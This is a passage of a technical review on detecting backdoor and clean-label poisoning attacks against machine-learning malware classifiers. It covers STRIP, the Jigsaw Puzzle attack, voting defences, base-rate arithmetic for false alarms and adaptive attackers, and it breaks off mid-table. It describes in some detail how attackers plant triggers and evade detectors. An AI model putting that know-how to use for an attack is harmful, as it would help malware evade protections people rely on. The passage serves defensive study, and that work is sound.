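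Distinguishing drifting files from an attacker's files matters more when the vendor retrains. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* argues that vendors must add drifting files to the training data but discard the attacker's. In a clean-label attack, both are harmless and correctly labelled, so an analyst who checks only whether a file is malicious would approve both. Making the poisoned files look new may even help the attacker, since a vendor that retrains on the most atypical files would select them, as *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* assumes.

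## Perturbed copies and second models

An unusual file may just be new, so some detectors test the classifier's verdict instead of the file. They either change the file slightly and check whether the classifier still passes it, or run the original file through a second model that the attacker probably hasn't poisoned and check whether the two verdicts agree.

### STRIP

STRIP, the test-time defence that failed against Xin and colleagues' attack, flags inputs whose verdicts change too little when the inputs are perturbed. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed it for images, where attackers usually want a trigger that works on any picture. Such a trigger overrides everything else in the image, so it should also override a second image blended with the first.

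One demonstration used a digit-reading network poisoned so that a small square in the corner made it read any digit as a 7. The network's answers varied when a clean 8 was blended in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, but it always answered 7 when the 8 had the square.

STRIP checks each input as follows.

1. It blends the input with each of N clean inputs chosen at random. Gao and colleagues mostly used 100.
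2. The classifier gives each blend a probability pᵢ for every class i.
3. STRIP calculates the entropy of each set of probabilities, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This is 0 when the classifier is certain and highest when it rates all classes equally likely.
4. It averages the N entropies and flags the input if the average is below a threshold. The defender sets the threshold on clean inputs, for instance so that 1% of them fall below it.

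At the 1% setting, STRIP caught every triggered photograph and traffic sign in the main tests, and 98.15% of the digits with the square trigger. Gao and colleagues write that this setting always kept the miss rate below 1%, but STRIP missed 1.85% of those digits.

The next table applies the formula to four invented files and a malware classifier, using four blends each.

| File | Probability of "benign" for each blend | Average entropy |
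|---|---|---|
| Malware with a trigger | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Harmless program, borderline | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Harmless program, plainly benign | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.11 |
| File whose verdict keeps flipping | 0.99, 0.02, 0.98, 0.03 | 0.14 |

A threshold of 0.2 separates the triggered malware from the borderline program, as intended. But it also flags the plainly benign program, which has lower entropy than the malware.

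The formula handles the last file poorly because it doesn't measure whether the predictions agree. Gao and colleagues describe entropy as the randomness of the predicted classes, but they calculate it separately for each blend, so it measures only how certain each prediction is. A defender could fix this by averaging the probabilities across blends before taking the entropy. The flipping file would then score almost exactly 1, while the plainly benign program would still score 0.11.

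### From images to programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) that most backdoor defences assume many classes, whereas a malware classifier has two. They argue this in detail only for Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that an unusually small trigger can push inputs into. With only two classes, it can't pick out an outlier. For STRIP, the worry would be that a blended input has only one other class to move to, so an unchanged verdict is weaker evidence of a trigger.

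The number of classes doesn't by itself determine how much the predictions vary. With two classes, if each blend of a clean file were equally likely to get either verdict, 100 blends would practically never all agree. Gao and colleagues' digit and photograph datasets each had ten classes, but the average entropy of clean inputs was about 0.2 for the digits and about 1 for the photographs. STRIP also had some success on Yang, Chen and colleagues' own two-class Android classifier when that classifier had an ordinary backdoor.

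A bigger difficulty is that features are discrete and depend on one another. The sum of two feature vectors may not describe any possible program, whereas a blend of two photographs still looks something like a photograph. If a feature is 1 when an app requests a permission and 0 otherwise, two apps that both request it add up to 2, a value that never appears in the training data. Yang, Chen and colleagues suspect that such inputs make the classifier less certain even when a trigger is present, which would hide the sign STRIP uses to detect the trigger. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP to other kinds of data by changing how it perturbs the input, but still relies on a trigger that works on any input.

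The plainly benign program in the table is probably the most serious problem. A calculator blended with a text editor still looks benign, so the classifier's verdicts on many harmless files will seem suspiciously stable. Blending in known malware would make more sense. A calculator with ransomware's features added should start to look malicious, while a trigger strong enough to hide one piece of malware might also hide the added features.

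Neither malware test of STRIP used this setup. Xin and colleagues appended benign content, and Yang, Chen and colleagues blended each app with 100 random clean ones. About 90% of their dataset was benign, so if they sampled it evenly, about 90 of those 100 apps would have been benign. Their results may therefore understate what a version designed for malware could do.

### Jigsaw Puzzle

The attack in *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2023) is based on the observation that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware. The attacker computes a trigger that should work only together with characteristics that the author's own malware already shares. The poisoning is clean-label, and the inserted apps make up 0.1% of the training set by default.

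Yang, Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 134,759 benign and 14,775 malicious Android apps, with a neural network as the classifier. Across ten target families, the poisoned network passed 74% to 98% of the family's malware with the trigger. It also passed 9% to 66% of other malware with the same trigger, so for some families the trigger protected much more than the target malware. F1 on ordinary files stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the clean network. When the researchers built triggers from working app code for three families, the network still passed 79% to 93% of the target malware.

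The researchers tested the Jigsaw Puzzle attack against four defences. Activation Clustering examines the training data, while MNTD and Neural Cleanse examine the finished model. STRIP is the only one that checks individual files at test time. The table compares STRIP's results for an ordinary backdoor, which works on any malware, with those for Jigsaw Puzzle triggers that protect three malware families.

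| Backdoor | AUC | Triggered apps flagged when 3% of clean apps are flagged | When 15% of clean apps are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.801 | 3.0% | 66.5% |
| Mobisec family | 0.486 | 3.0% | 11.7% |
| Leadbolt family | 0.396 | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| Tencentprotect family | 0.472 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

Even against the ordinary backdoor, STRIP did no better than random flagging at a 3% false-alarm rate. It became useful only at 15%, a rate that would quarantine about 14,800 of the 98,880 benign files that LightGBM passed in the opening example. Against Jigsaw Puzzle, it did worse than random flagging at 15%, so verdicts on triggered apps tended to be slightly less stable than those on clean ones.

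These results don't measure how often induced false negatives are detected, however. Each test used 2,000 triggered apps, including harmless ones. If the researchers drew them at random from the whole dataset, fewer than three on average would have belonged to the protected family. The rest would mostly have been harmless apps and other authors' malware, where the trigger had little or nothing to hide. The results show that STRIP can't recognise the trigger in an arbitrary app, but they are much weaker evidence about the files a defender needs to catch. MNTD was also the only defence that Yang, Chen and colleagues tested against triggers built from working code.

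There are still good reasons to expect STRIP to miss the protected malware. Blending an app with others dilutes the characteristics the trigger needs, so the backdoor may stop working and the predictions may vary as they would for a clean file. Gao and colleagues say that STRIP may miss triggers that work only on some classes, and they exclude such attacks from their claims. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) likewise finds, in another setting, that entropy is low only when the trigger keeps working after the perturbation.

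### Looking for verdicts that change

A perturbation that breaks the trigger should make a protected file's verdict unusually unstable. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* tests this on network traffic and Android apps. The detector finds the features that matter most to the classifier and replaces their values with those from a random training file, usually one of the other class. It repeats this many times with increasing numbers of replaced features. At each level, it measures the percentage change from the starting value in the classifier's average raw malware score, before conversion to a probability.

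This is compatible with STRIP because one method adds another app's features to a file, which leaves a trigger made of added features in place, while the other replaces features, which can remove the trigger. So whether protected malware looks too stable or too unstable depends on the perturbation, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure which to expect.

In one traffic experiment, the researchers left Gmail traffic out of the training data so it could stand in for new software. When they replaced 100 features, the score changed by about 225% for poisoned traffic, about 150% for Gmail traffic, and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. New harmless traffic therefore also looked unstable, though less so than poisoned traffic.

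The Android experiment is closer to this report's question. The researchers used 152,188 apps and poisoned networks at a 2% rate with Severi and colleagues' attack, which succeeded 59% to 73% of the time. They perturbed each app 10,000 times at each perturbation level. The scores of triggered apps moved most, followed by those of malware from families missing from the training data, and then those of familiar apps. The study shows these results only as curves and gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for Android. All the unfamiliar apps were malicious, so the experiment doesn't show how often new harmless apps would cause false alarms.

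Measuring change as a percentage could also cause trouble. A score that moves from −0.1 to 0.1 has changed by 200%, the same as one that moves from −5 to 5, even though the first file was borderline to begin with and the second had been classified very confidently as benign.

The researchers also ran DUBIOUS, an earlier detector by two of them, on the traffic data. DUBIOUS records how the classifier's outputs change when known clean files are perturbed, and flags files whose outputs change differently. It caught 96% of the poisoned traffic but made errors on 32% of the test set. If half of that set was poisoned, it wrongly flagged about 60% of the clean traffic. On the Gmail traffic left out of training, its error rate rose to 72%.

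All of these tests used triggers. A file protected by triggerless poisoning has no added pattern to remove, but the model may pass it only because it closely resembles the attacker's planted copies. Altering the file to resemble them less could restore the malicious verdict, so an unstable verdict is the more plausible sign of this kind of poisoning. It is unclear how large an alteration that would take, and a large one would also change the verdicts on many harmless files.

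### An earlier snapshot

The defender can also leave the file unchanged and check it with a second model. The ideal choice is the clean model from the definition of an induced false negative, since it would catch every such file. A version of the classifier saved before the poisoning began may be the closest available substitute. The vendor would run each passed file through this older version and quarantine any that it flags. Unlike comparing each family's accuracy before and after retraining, this could expose a single protected file.

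None of the experiments described here measured this, so the case for it rests on argument. The old model helps only if it was trained on files that predate the attack, and the vendor may not know when the attack began. If the attacker planted poisoned files two years ago and the old model is one year old, both models could pass the malware. The new model may also have been fine-tuned from the old one. That does no harm if the old model is clean, but any poison in it may carry over.

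Using an old model for comparison can cause both missed malware and false alarms. The old model may not recognise new malware that a clean, up-to-date model would catch. It will also disagree with the current model wherever retraining corrected a mistake, such as flagging harmless programs made with a new compiler. If the old model flags 2% of the benign files that the current one passes, the detector's false-alarm rate on those files is 2%, however good the current model is.

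### Votes from separate training sets

A vendor with no clean snapshot can try to confine the poison to a few models. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k groups and trains one model on each. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each file to a group using only that file's content and label. The models then vote on every new file. One inserted file changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

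Suppose m models vote "malicious" and b vote "benign", and ties count as benign. A malicious verdict is then guaranteed to survive the insertion or removal of up to

r = ⌊(m − b − 1) / 2⌋

training files, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 101 models and a vote of 80 to 21, r is 29. If 29 models switch sides, the vote is still 51 to 50 for "malicious", but one more switch reverses it. The division by two is there because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

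The theorem also helps a defender whose training set may already be poisoned. If the models pass a file by 60 votes to 41, at least ten of them would have to switch to reverse the verdict. So if the attacker inserted no more than nine files, the same models trained without them would also have passed the file, and it isn't an induced false negative. A detector could quarantine every file that passed by a margin small enough for the amount of poison the defender fears to have changed the verdict. This would catch every false negative that poisoning induced in the vote, provided the defender had not underestimated the amount of poison, but it would also flag every harmless file that passed by such a small margin.

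The guarantee reduces accuracy because each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi tested it on images, and the table shows how many training images an attacker could insert or remove while at least half of the test predictions provably stayed the same.

| Image set | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
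| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

For the photographs, nine images were 0.018% of the training set, and accuracy with 50 models was only 70%. Using 250 models lowered accuracy further and weakened the guarantee.

On EMBER, withstanding the 6,000 files of Severi and colleagues' 1% attack would take more than 12,000 models, each trained on fewer than 50 programs, which is impractical. Triggerless attacks that insert five files per target are easier to withstand. A lead of 11 votes is enough, and 101 models would each have almost 6,000 programs to train on. At 100 files per target, at least 201 models would all have to agree. A voting defence of this type was among the six that failed to stop the triggerless attack from 2026. The theorem gives no guarantee when there are more poisoned files than the lead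 can offset.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by reusing each file in several models in a controlled way. But there may be little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting over separate groups is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the models learn from their data as efficiently as possible.

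Each model's training data must be independent, including anything computed from it beforehand. Levine and Feizi had to correct an existing image model that took its scaling constants from the whole training set even when it trained on a small part. A malware defender could easily make the same mistake when selecting features. Yang, Chen and colleagues used a model to choose their 10,000 most useful features before training. If a defender did that on the full dataset, a single inserted file could affect every model, and the proof would no longer hold.

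Separate training sets also don't help if the malware would fool the models even without poisoning. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, the guarantee covers a trigger only if the trigger needs poisoned training data to work. It therefore doesn't cover the EMBER trigger that got almost 90% of malware past a clean network.

### Another vendor's engine

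Using another vendor's engine avoids training hundreds of weak models. That engine must have been trained on different files, with labels from a different source, because a different vendor or model design isn't enough. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, the attacker computed triggers on networks with 32 or 2,048 hidden neurons and used them against one with 1,024, which still passed 90% to 99% of the protected malware as benign. These networks were all the same basic type, but the triggerless attack from 2026 also worked on eight quite different classifiers trained on the same poisoned data.

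Two vendors that collect files from VirusTotal may both pick up the attacker's files. They may also use each other's verdicts as labels. If vendor A's poisoned engine passes some malware as benign and vendor B copies that label, B's model can learn A's mistake without receiving the original poisoned files. An attack on the label source, such as Lan and colleagues' label spoofing, could mislead both vendors at once.

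Suppose a clean second engine would catch 90% of the protected malware, but one poisoned by the same attack would catch only 10%. If there is a 30% chance that the second engine is poisoned, its expected detection rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%, or 66%. Adding a third engine that uses the same files and labels would barely help, because it would mostly be poisoned in the same cases.

Security products combine different types of detector. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes a Windows system that uses models with different feature sets alongside hand-written signatures for well-known malware families. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) explains that the system labels a file malicious if any one of three defences does. Its designers built it to catch malware altered to evade detection, so its performance doesn't show how well it would work against poisoning. The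 signatures are still attractive as a second check because planted training files can't change a hand-written rule, but the signatures added only a little to the system's detection rate.

### Watching the program run

Dynamic analysis runs the file in a sandbox and records what it does, such as encrypting documents or contacting a remote server. This could expose protected malware because the trigger only has to influence a classifier that reads the file. Severi and colleagues' sandbox runs show that malware can carry a trigger and still visibly behave maliciously, although the runs didn't test a detector.

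The method used to judge the recorded behaviour must also be independent of the poison. Fixed rules are, but many systems train a second classifier on behaviour, often with the same labels. In clean-label poisoning, the inserted programs behave harmlessly, so the second classifier learns nothing false from them unless the trigger also shows up in their behaviour. If the attacker has instead planted malware labelled benign, the second classifier learns to classify malicious behaviour as benign, and may pass the target for the same reason as the static classifier.

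A sandbox run without malicious behavior doesn't prove that a file is harmless either. Some malware waits for a certain date or command, or does nothing when it detects a sandbox. Sandboxes can't handle every file that the classifier passes, so it would be more practical to run only those flagged by a detector that needs less compute. This would clear some of the false alarms, but malware that the detector missed would never reach the sandbox.

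## What a reported detection rate means

Sandboxes and analysts can examine only a limited number of files, so a detector's value depends on how many benign files it sends them along with the malware. A detection rate doesn't measure this. In a sound evaluation, researchers also report which malicious files the rate covers, what share of benign files the detector flags, how they set the threshold, and how much malware the detector still catches at a threshold strict enough for daily use.

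### Which files count

Suppose 1,000 malicious files carry a trigger. The poisoned classifier passes 990 of them, and a clean one would have passed 890 of those. These figures are close to the EMBER results in the PBP experiments. Only the other 100 are induced false negatives. If a detector flags 495 of the 990 passed files, including 20 of those 100, a researcher could truthfully report any of three detection rates.

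| Files in the denominator | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempted attacks | 495 | 49.5% |
| 990 files that the poisoned classifier passed | 495 | 50% |
| 100 files that it passed because of poisoning | 20 | 20% |

Only the 20% figure measures detection of poisoning. The detector in this example mostly catches malware that would also have fooled a clean model.

Published rates differ in the same way. *A defensive strategy for detecting targeted adversarial poisoning attacks* (Wood, 2021) reports detecting 80% of target files on average, while the 94.07% rate from Wood and Johnstone covers only successful attacks. Wood's attack starts with malware that the model already detects and doesn't alter the files, so nearly all its successes should be false negatives induced by the poisoning.

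### Three finds and 12,800 false alarms

Suppose a classifier passes 1,000,000 files, of which 20 are targets (malware that poisoning caused it to pass) and the rest are benign. At its stricter threshold, Shapira and colleagues' autoencoder caught 15.72% of targets and flagged 1.28% of benign files. At those rates, it would catch about 3 of the 20 targets and flag about 12,800 benign files.

The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If π is the share of passed files that are induced false negatives, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

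precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

Here precision is about 0.025%, or one correct flag in roughly 4,070. For half the flags to be correct, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, which requires

a = πd / (1 − π).

If 20 files in a million are malicious and the detector catches 15.72% of them, it can flag only about 3 benign files in a million, a false-alarm rate of 0.00031%, for at least half of the flagged files to be malicious. The autoencoder's false-alarm rate is about 4,000 times higher. Even a detector that caught all 20 malicious files could flag no more than 20 benign ones.

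Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument in 2000 about systems that search computer logs for break-ins. In his example, which has the same proportions, a small network produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusive record and flags one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% are correct. The detection rate matters much less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate only reduces the share of correct alarms from about 66% to 58%.

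Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Every anomaly detector in the test results he reviewed had a false-alarm rate at least ten times too high for his example. Anomaly detectors flag whatever looks unusual, as do most of the malware detectors described so far.

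Accuracy does not reveal this problem. In the example with a million files, the autoencoder would classify 98.7% of them correctly, while a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.998% correctly. Chen and colleagues still present KuafuDet's main result as accuracy, and Kozák and Jureček summarise the system by its accuracy gain of at least 15%.

The figure of 20 in a million is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real one. Most vendors may have no induced false negatives most of the time, in which case every flag is wrong. During a large attack there might be 2,000 in a million, and the autoencoder's precision would rise to about 2.4%. The ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate is more stable than precision. The autoencoder's ratio is 12.3, so when malware is rare, the share of malware in its quarantine is about 12 times the share among all the files the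 classifier passed.

In practice, the files a classifier passes also include ordinary false negatives, malware it would miss even without poisoning. If a tenth of incoming files were malicious and LightGBM had the error rates given at the start, about 1,900 of every million passed files would be ordinary false negatives. A detector that flagged 15.72% of both kinds would find about 300 ordinary false negatives and 3 induced ones. A combined rate would almost entirely measure how well the detector finds ordinary false negatives, so a study should report the two rates separately.

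### Setting the threshold

Researchers sometimes choose a threshold on the same files they use to measure the detection rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists this among ten common mistakes, because a defender can't tune a threshold on files that haven't arrived yet. Researchers can avoid it by setting the threshold on one group of files and measuring the detection and false-positive rates on another.

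It is much harder to show that a false-alarm rate is low enough. If a detector flags none of n benign files, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. EMBER's test set has 100,000 benign files, so flagging none of them would show only that the rate is below about 0.003%, about ten times the 0.00031% that the autoencoder would need. Confirming the lower rate would take nearly a million benign files, and more if many of them were versions of the same programs.

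AUC doesn't help either, because it averages over all possible thresholds, including those with false-alarm rates of 20% or 50%, which no vendor would accept. STRIP had an AUC of 0.801 against an ordinary backdoor on Android, but its detection rate at 3% false alarms was no better than chance. Arp and colleagues recommend plotting detection against false alarms only up to a false-alarm rate that the defender could handle.

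In another check, from Axelsson, a looser threshold should catch more targets than keeping the strict threshold and flagging some of the remaining files at random, at the same false-alarm rate. The autoencoder's looser threshold fails this check. It caught 20.91% of targets at a false-alarm rate of 12.83%, while keeping the strict threshold and flagging 11.7% of the remaining files at random would catch about 25.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

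Poison can also move the threshold itself. Suppose a defender sets the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 1% of reference files, but 2% of those files are poisoned and score higher than any clean file. The threshold then falls in the middle of the poisoned files' scores. The detector flags no clean files, and malware that scores like the poisoned files has only an even chance of being caught. In general, if the defender aims to flag a share α of the reference files and a larger share p is poisoned in this way, the chance is

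α / p.

At a target of 0.1% it falls to one in 20, and at 0.001% to one in 2,000. The strict thresholds needed for rare malware are therefore the easiest to corrupt. Shapira and colleagues set their stricter threshold at the largest error on any clean training file. If those files had included a single poisoned one with a large enough error, it could have raised the threshold above the target's score. An evaluation should repeat the calibration with poisoned files included, unless the defender really has a clean set.

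### Test files like the real ones

Many studies shuffle their files before dividing them into training and test sets, so some training files are newer than some test files. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on two Android classifiers, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. With shuffled files, the F1 score was 0.91 for Drebin and 0.83 for MaMaDroid. Training only on 2014 apps and testing only on later ones lowered the scores to 0.58 and 0.32.

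Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test. All training files must be older than all test files, the benign and malicious files in each test period must come from the same dates, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware. The share of malware can greatly change the result. One version of MaMaDroid scored 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. It caught the same proportion of malware both times, but raised more false alarms when there were more benign apps. The researchers chose 10% after finding estimates for Android that ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

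The benign files used to test a test-time detector should be newer than both the classifier's training data and the detector's reference files. Otherwise the test leaves out files built with the new compilers and frameworks that are likely to cause false alarms. The vendor also needs to repeat the measurement after updates, since *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the study, reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

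The source of the files matters as much as their date. Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and the Drebin classifier caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, the classifier caught 84.6%. One of the five features that most strongly suggested a benign app was the address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. Similarly, if a detector's benign files came from one source and the protected malware from another, it could seem to detect poisoning when it was detecting the source.

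Tests should also use working programs. Adding a section to a real program also changes its size and byte counts, but a researcher who edits a feature vector may change only the number of sections. The edited vector may then describe an impossible file, which a detector could flag for an inconsistency that no real attack would produce. Shapira and colleagues tried their attack on 20 real malware samples from VirusTotal. That is enough to show that an attack can work, but too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. A detector that caught 3 of 20 files could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

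The choice of targets affects how far a result applies. Shapira and colleagues' 23,400 trials cover the 234 largest of EMBER's 916 malware families, each with at least 100 files. The results may not hold for malware with few known relatives, which an attacker might most want to protect. Evaluators should also repeat each attack with different random seeds, because the same poisoned data can produce a strong backdoor in one training run and a weak one in another.

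### How backdoor defences are usually tested

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. They found that 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, small collections of handwritten digits and photographs. Only 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and tries to get past it. About 5% reported running time, and most didn't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack. Clean-label attacks, which matter most for malware, were largely missing.

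The researchers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on images. Several defences that worked on images of digits failed on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs. Some defences also severely reduced the accuracy of models that had not been poisoned. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one defence left these models with an average accuracy of 3.6%, while another left them with 82.4%. The researchers also repeated one attack ten times with the same settings. Accuracy on clean images stayed stable for most defences, but the attack's success rate varied widely for more than half of them.

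These experiments show that a good result from one training run on one dataset is weak evidence about results from another dataset or training run. They don't establish how well malware detectors work, and most of the defences tested clean the data or repair the model instead of checking individual files.

The problem extends beyond backdoor research. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers on machine learning from leading security conferences for ten kinds of mistake and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers to some degree, and 73% used information that wouldn't be available in practice. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 authors about these findings, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might contain at least one of the mistakes.

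### Three malware studies compared

The table sets out what the three main studies of malware detectors measured.

| | Wood and Johnstone | Chen and colleagues | Shapira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Zero-day malware | Android malware in general, disguised with added features | One Windows file at a time, with three added sections |
| Data | Not stated in the abstract | 16,000 apps for training, about 4,000 for testing | EMBER, 100 files from each of 234 families |
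| Denominator | Successful attacks | All malware in the test set | 23,400 targets |
| Detection rate | 94.07% | Not reported; the SVM's miss rate fell from 62.6% to 12.6% under the strongest attack | 15.72% for the autoencoder at its stricter threshold |
| False-alarm rate | Not stated in the abstract | Not reported for the detector itself | 1.28% |
| Adaptive attacker | Not stated in the abstract | Not tested | No test reported |

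Wood and Johnstone's detector catches 94.07% of attacks, but this does not show that it is six times as good as the autoencoder. To match the autoencoder's ratio of 12.3, it must flag no more than about 7.7% of benign files. If it flags more, malware will make up a smaller share of the files it quarantines than of those the autoencoder quarantines. If it flags only 0.1%, it is far better than the autoencoder. The abstract does not show which is true.

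KuafuDet's figures can't be ranked against either rate, because they include the effect of retraining and don't count induced false negatives separately. Shapira and colleagues give the most complete numbers, which is partly why their detector looks the worst. They also tested it against an attack with far more poison than most, so their result may be due as much to the attack as to the detector.

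A fair comparison would put all three detectors behind the same poisoned neural network, set each to the same false-alarm rate on the same recent benign files, and count only malware that a clean network catches.

### What a quarantined file costs

Someone or something has to decide what happens to each quarantined file. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate by Miller and colleagues that an average company can label about 80 files a day by hand. At that pace, the 12,800 benign files in the example would take 160 working days. If a company passed a million files every day, its analysts would fall behind once the false-alarm rate exceeded 0.008%.

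Automatic analysis would reduce the load. If a sandbox cleared 99% of the harmless files, 128 would remain for the analysts, still more than a day's work. It might also clear some of the three malicious files. The detector also needs computing time. At three seconds per file, KuafuDet's upper limit, one machine would take almost 35 days to check a million files.

Pendlebury and colleagues weigh any improvement in the classifier against the number of files quarantined. In their tests, holding back Drebin's least reliable verdicts raised its average F1 score over two years from 0.58 to 0.72, but put 10,283 apps in quarantine. Labelling 709 apps and retraining on them gave 0.71. When the only problem is that the software is new, labelling a few well-chosen apps can therefore help nearly as much as a large quarantine. It is less likely to help against targeted poisoning, because the method picks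 the apps that the classifier is least certain about.

Whether a quarantine is worth its cost depends on the harm it prevents. If examining a file costs c and letting a malicious one run costs h, examining flagged files pays off on average when

precision × h > c.

At one correct flag in 4,070 and an assumed $50 per file, the malware would have to do more than about $200,000 of damage to justify the expense. Ransomware in a hospital could easily do that, but most adware couldn't. The calculation also leaves out the delay for people waiting to install the other 4,069 files, who may need that software.

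## Attackers who know about the detector

Most of the detection rates described so far come from attacks whose designers did not consider a test-time detector. An attacker who knows that the vendor checks files the classifier passes as benign will design the attack to evade that check. None of the three main malware studies reports a test against this kind of attacker, which researchers call an adaptive attacker.

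### What the attacker knows and controls

An adaptive attacker may know some or all of the detector's signal (such as distance from ordinary benign files), its threshold, and the reference files that define normal. The attacker may also control the training files, the malware that reaches the detector, or both. In triggerless poisoning, the attacker controls training files but leaves the malware unchanged. An attacker who pads an app to make it less similar to known malware changes only the malware. A trigger attack requires control of both the training files and the malware.

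An attacker can evade the detector without knowing its exact threshold. Anyone can install most antivirus products, so an attacker can try variants of a file on a private copy until one gets through, and the vendor may never see the failed attempts. Running the detector on the vendor's servers would let the vendor notice and limit these attempts, but customers would then have to upload every file the classifier passes, or at least its features. The reference files are harder to discover, especially if they are a company's own software.

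### Shaping the signal along with the verdict

The general objection to test-time detection runs as follows.

1. The detector's signal depends on the training data, either through the poisoned model or through a norm based on the same files.
2. The attacker can add files to that data.
3. Adding files can change the signal that the malware produces as well as its verdict.
4. The attacker can therefore choose files that get the malware past both the classifier and the detector.

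The conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because an attacker who can influence a signal can't necessarily set it to a chosen value. In the two-neuron example, neuron a responds to suspicious features. The protected malware's output on a has to fall from 2.5 to 1.1 to come within three standard deviations of the benign average. Training on harmless programs that carry the trigger doesn't weaken the neuron's response to suspicious features, because their output on a is already low. Training on malware labelled benign could weaken it. The attacker could contaminate the norm instead, but that requires controlling a larger share of the reference files than most of these attacks do.

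Some detectors rely on a reference that poisoning can't affect, such as a hand-written signature, a classifier saved before the attack began, or a norm based on software that the defender has verified. The attacker then has to get past a fixed check by changing only the malware, which is ordinary evasion. This isn't necessarily hard, since some triggers fool even a clean network.

A change that helps the attacker fool the classifier may also make the malware easier for the detector to catch. An experiment in August 2026 found several such conflicts.

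### A classifier paired with a drift detector

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* is the closest test on malware. The researchers attacked a small neural network paired with either CADE or Transcendent. An attack on the pair succeeded only if the network classified the malware as benign and the drift detector didn't rank it among the month's most unusual files, which an analyst would inspect.

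BODMAS supplied 4,741 malicious and 17,565 benign Windows programs for training, and AndroZoo supplied 4,542 malicious and 40,947 benign Android apps. In most tests, the analyst inspected 500 files out of 6,212 programs or 4,103 apps from a later month. The detector could flag about 8% of the programs or 12% of the apps, a far larger share than a vendor receiving a million files a day could examine.

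The attacker knew a tenth of the training files and used them to train surrogate models, which stood in for the vendor's models. The attacker then used a surrogate to find a single change that could be added to any malware. In the poisoning tests, the inserted benign files carried the same change as the trigger. The table shows how much malware carrying the change got past the classifier alone when the attacker used a surrogate classifier, averaged over 30 runs. The last column is the difference between the other two.

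| Data and largest change allowed | Passed without poisoning | Passed after poisoning | Added by poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 77.7% | 85.5% | 7.8 points |
| BODMAS, 0.5 | 97.6% | 99.9% | 2.3 points |
| BODMAS, 1 | 100% | 100% | none |
| AndroZoo, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% | 15.7 points |
| AndroZoo, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% | 1.1 points |

The largest change got all the BODMAS malware past a clean network, so poisoning could not increase the number of misses. Even with the smallest changes, most of the misses were not induced false negatives. The differences are approximate, because the clean and poisoned networks came from separate training runs. The malware in these tests came from the network's training set, although the researchers report similar results for malware from the later month.

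Inserting more poisoned files raised the attack's success rate or left it about the same when the classifier was used alone, but sometimes lowered it when the classifier was paired with CADE. The researchers attribute this to CADE's autoencoder, which has to rebuild every training file from a short list of numbers. Telling many similar poisoned files apart takes room, and there is little near the centre of the benign class. The autoencoder therefore places files with the trigger farther out, where they look less benign.

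The next table tests that explanation. It gives the average anomaly score of the triggered files relative to the benign class at the lowest and highest amounts of poison, which were 100 and 1,000 inserted files for BODMAS and 500 and 4,000 for AndroZoo. A higher score is better for the defender.

| Data | Numbers per compressed file | Surrogate classifier | Large surrogate autoencoder | Small surrogate autoencoder |
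|---|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 8 | 705 → 724 | 386 → 635 | 504 → 1,016 |
| BODMAS | 128 | 2.49 → 1.85 | 3.66 → 1.88 | 15.2 → 14.6 |
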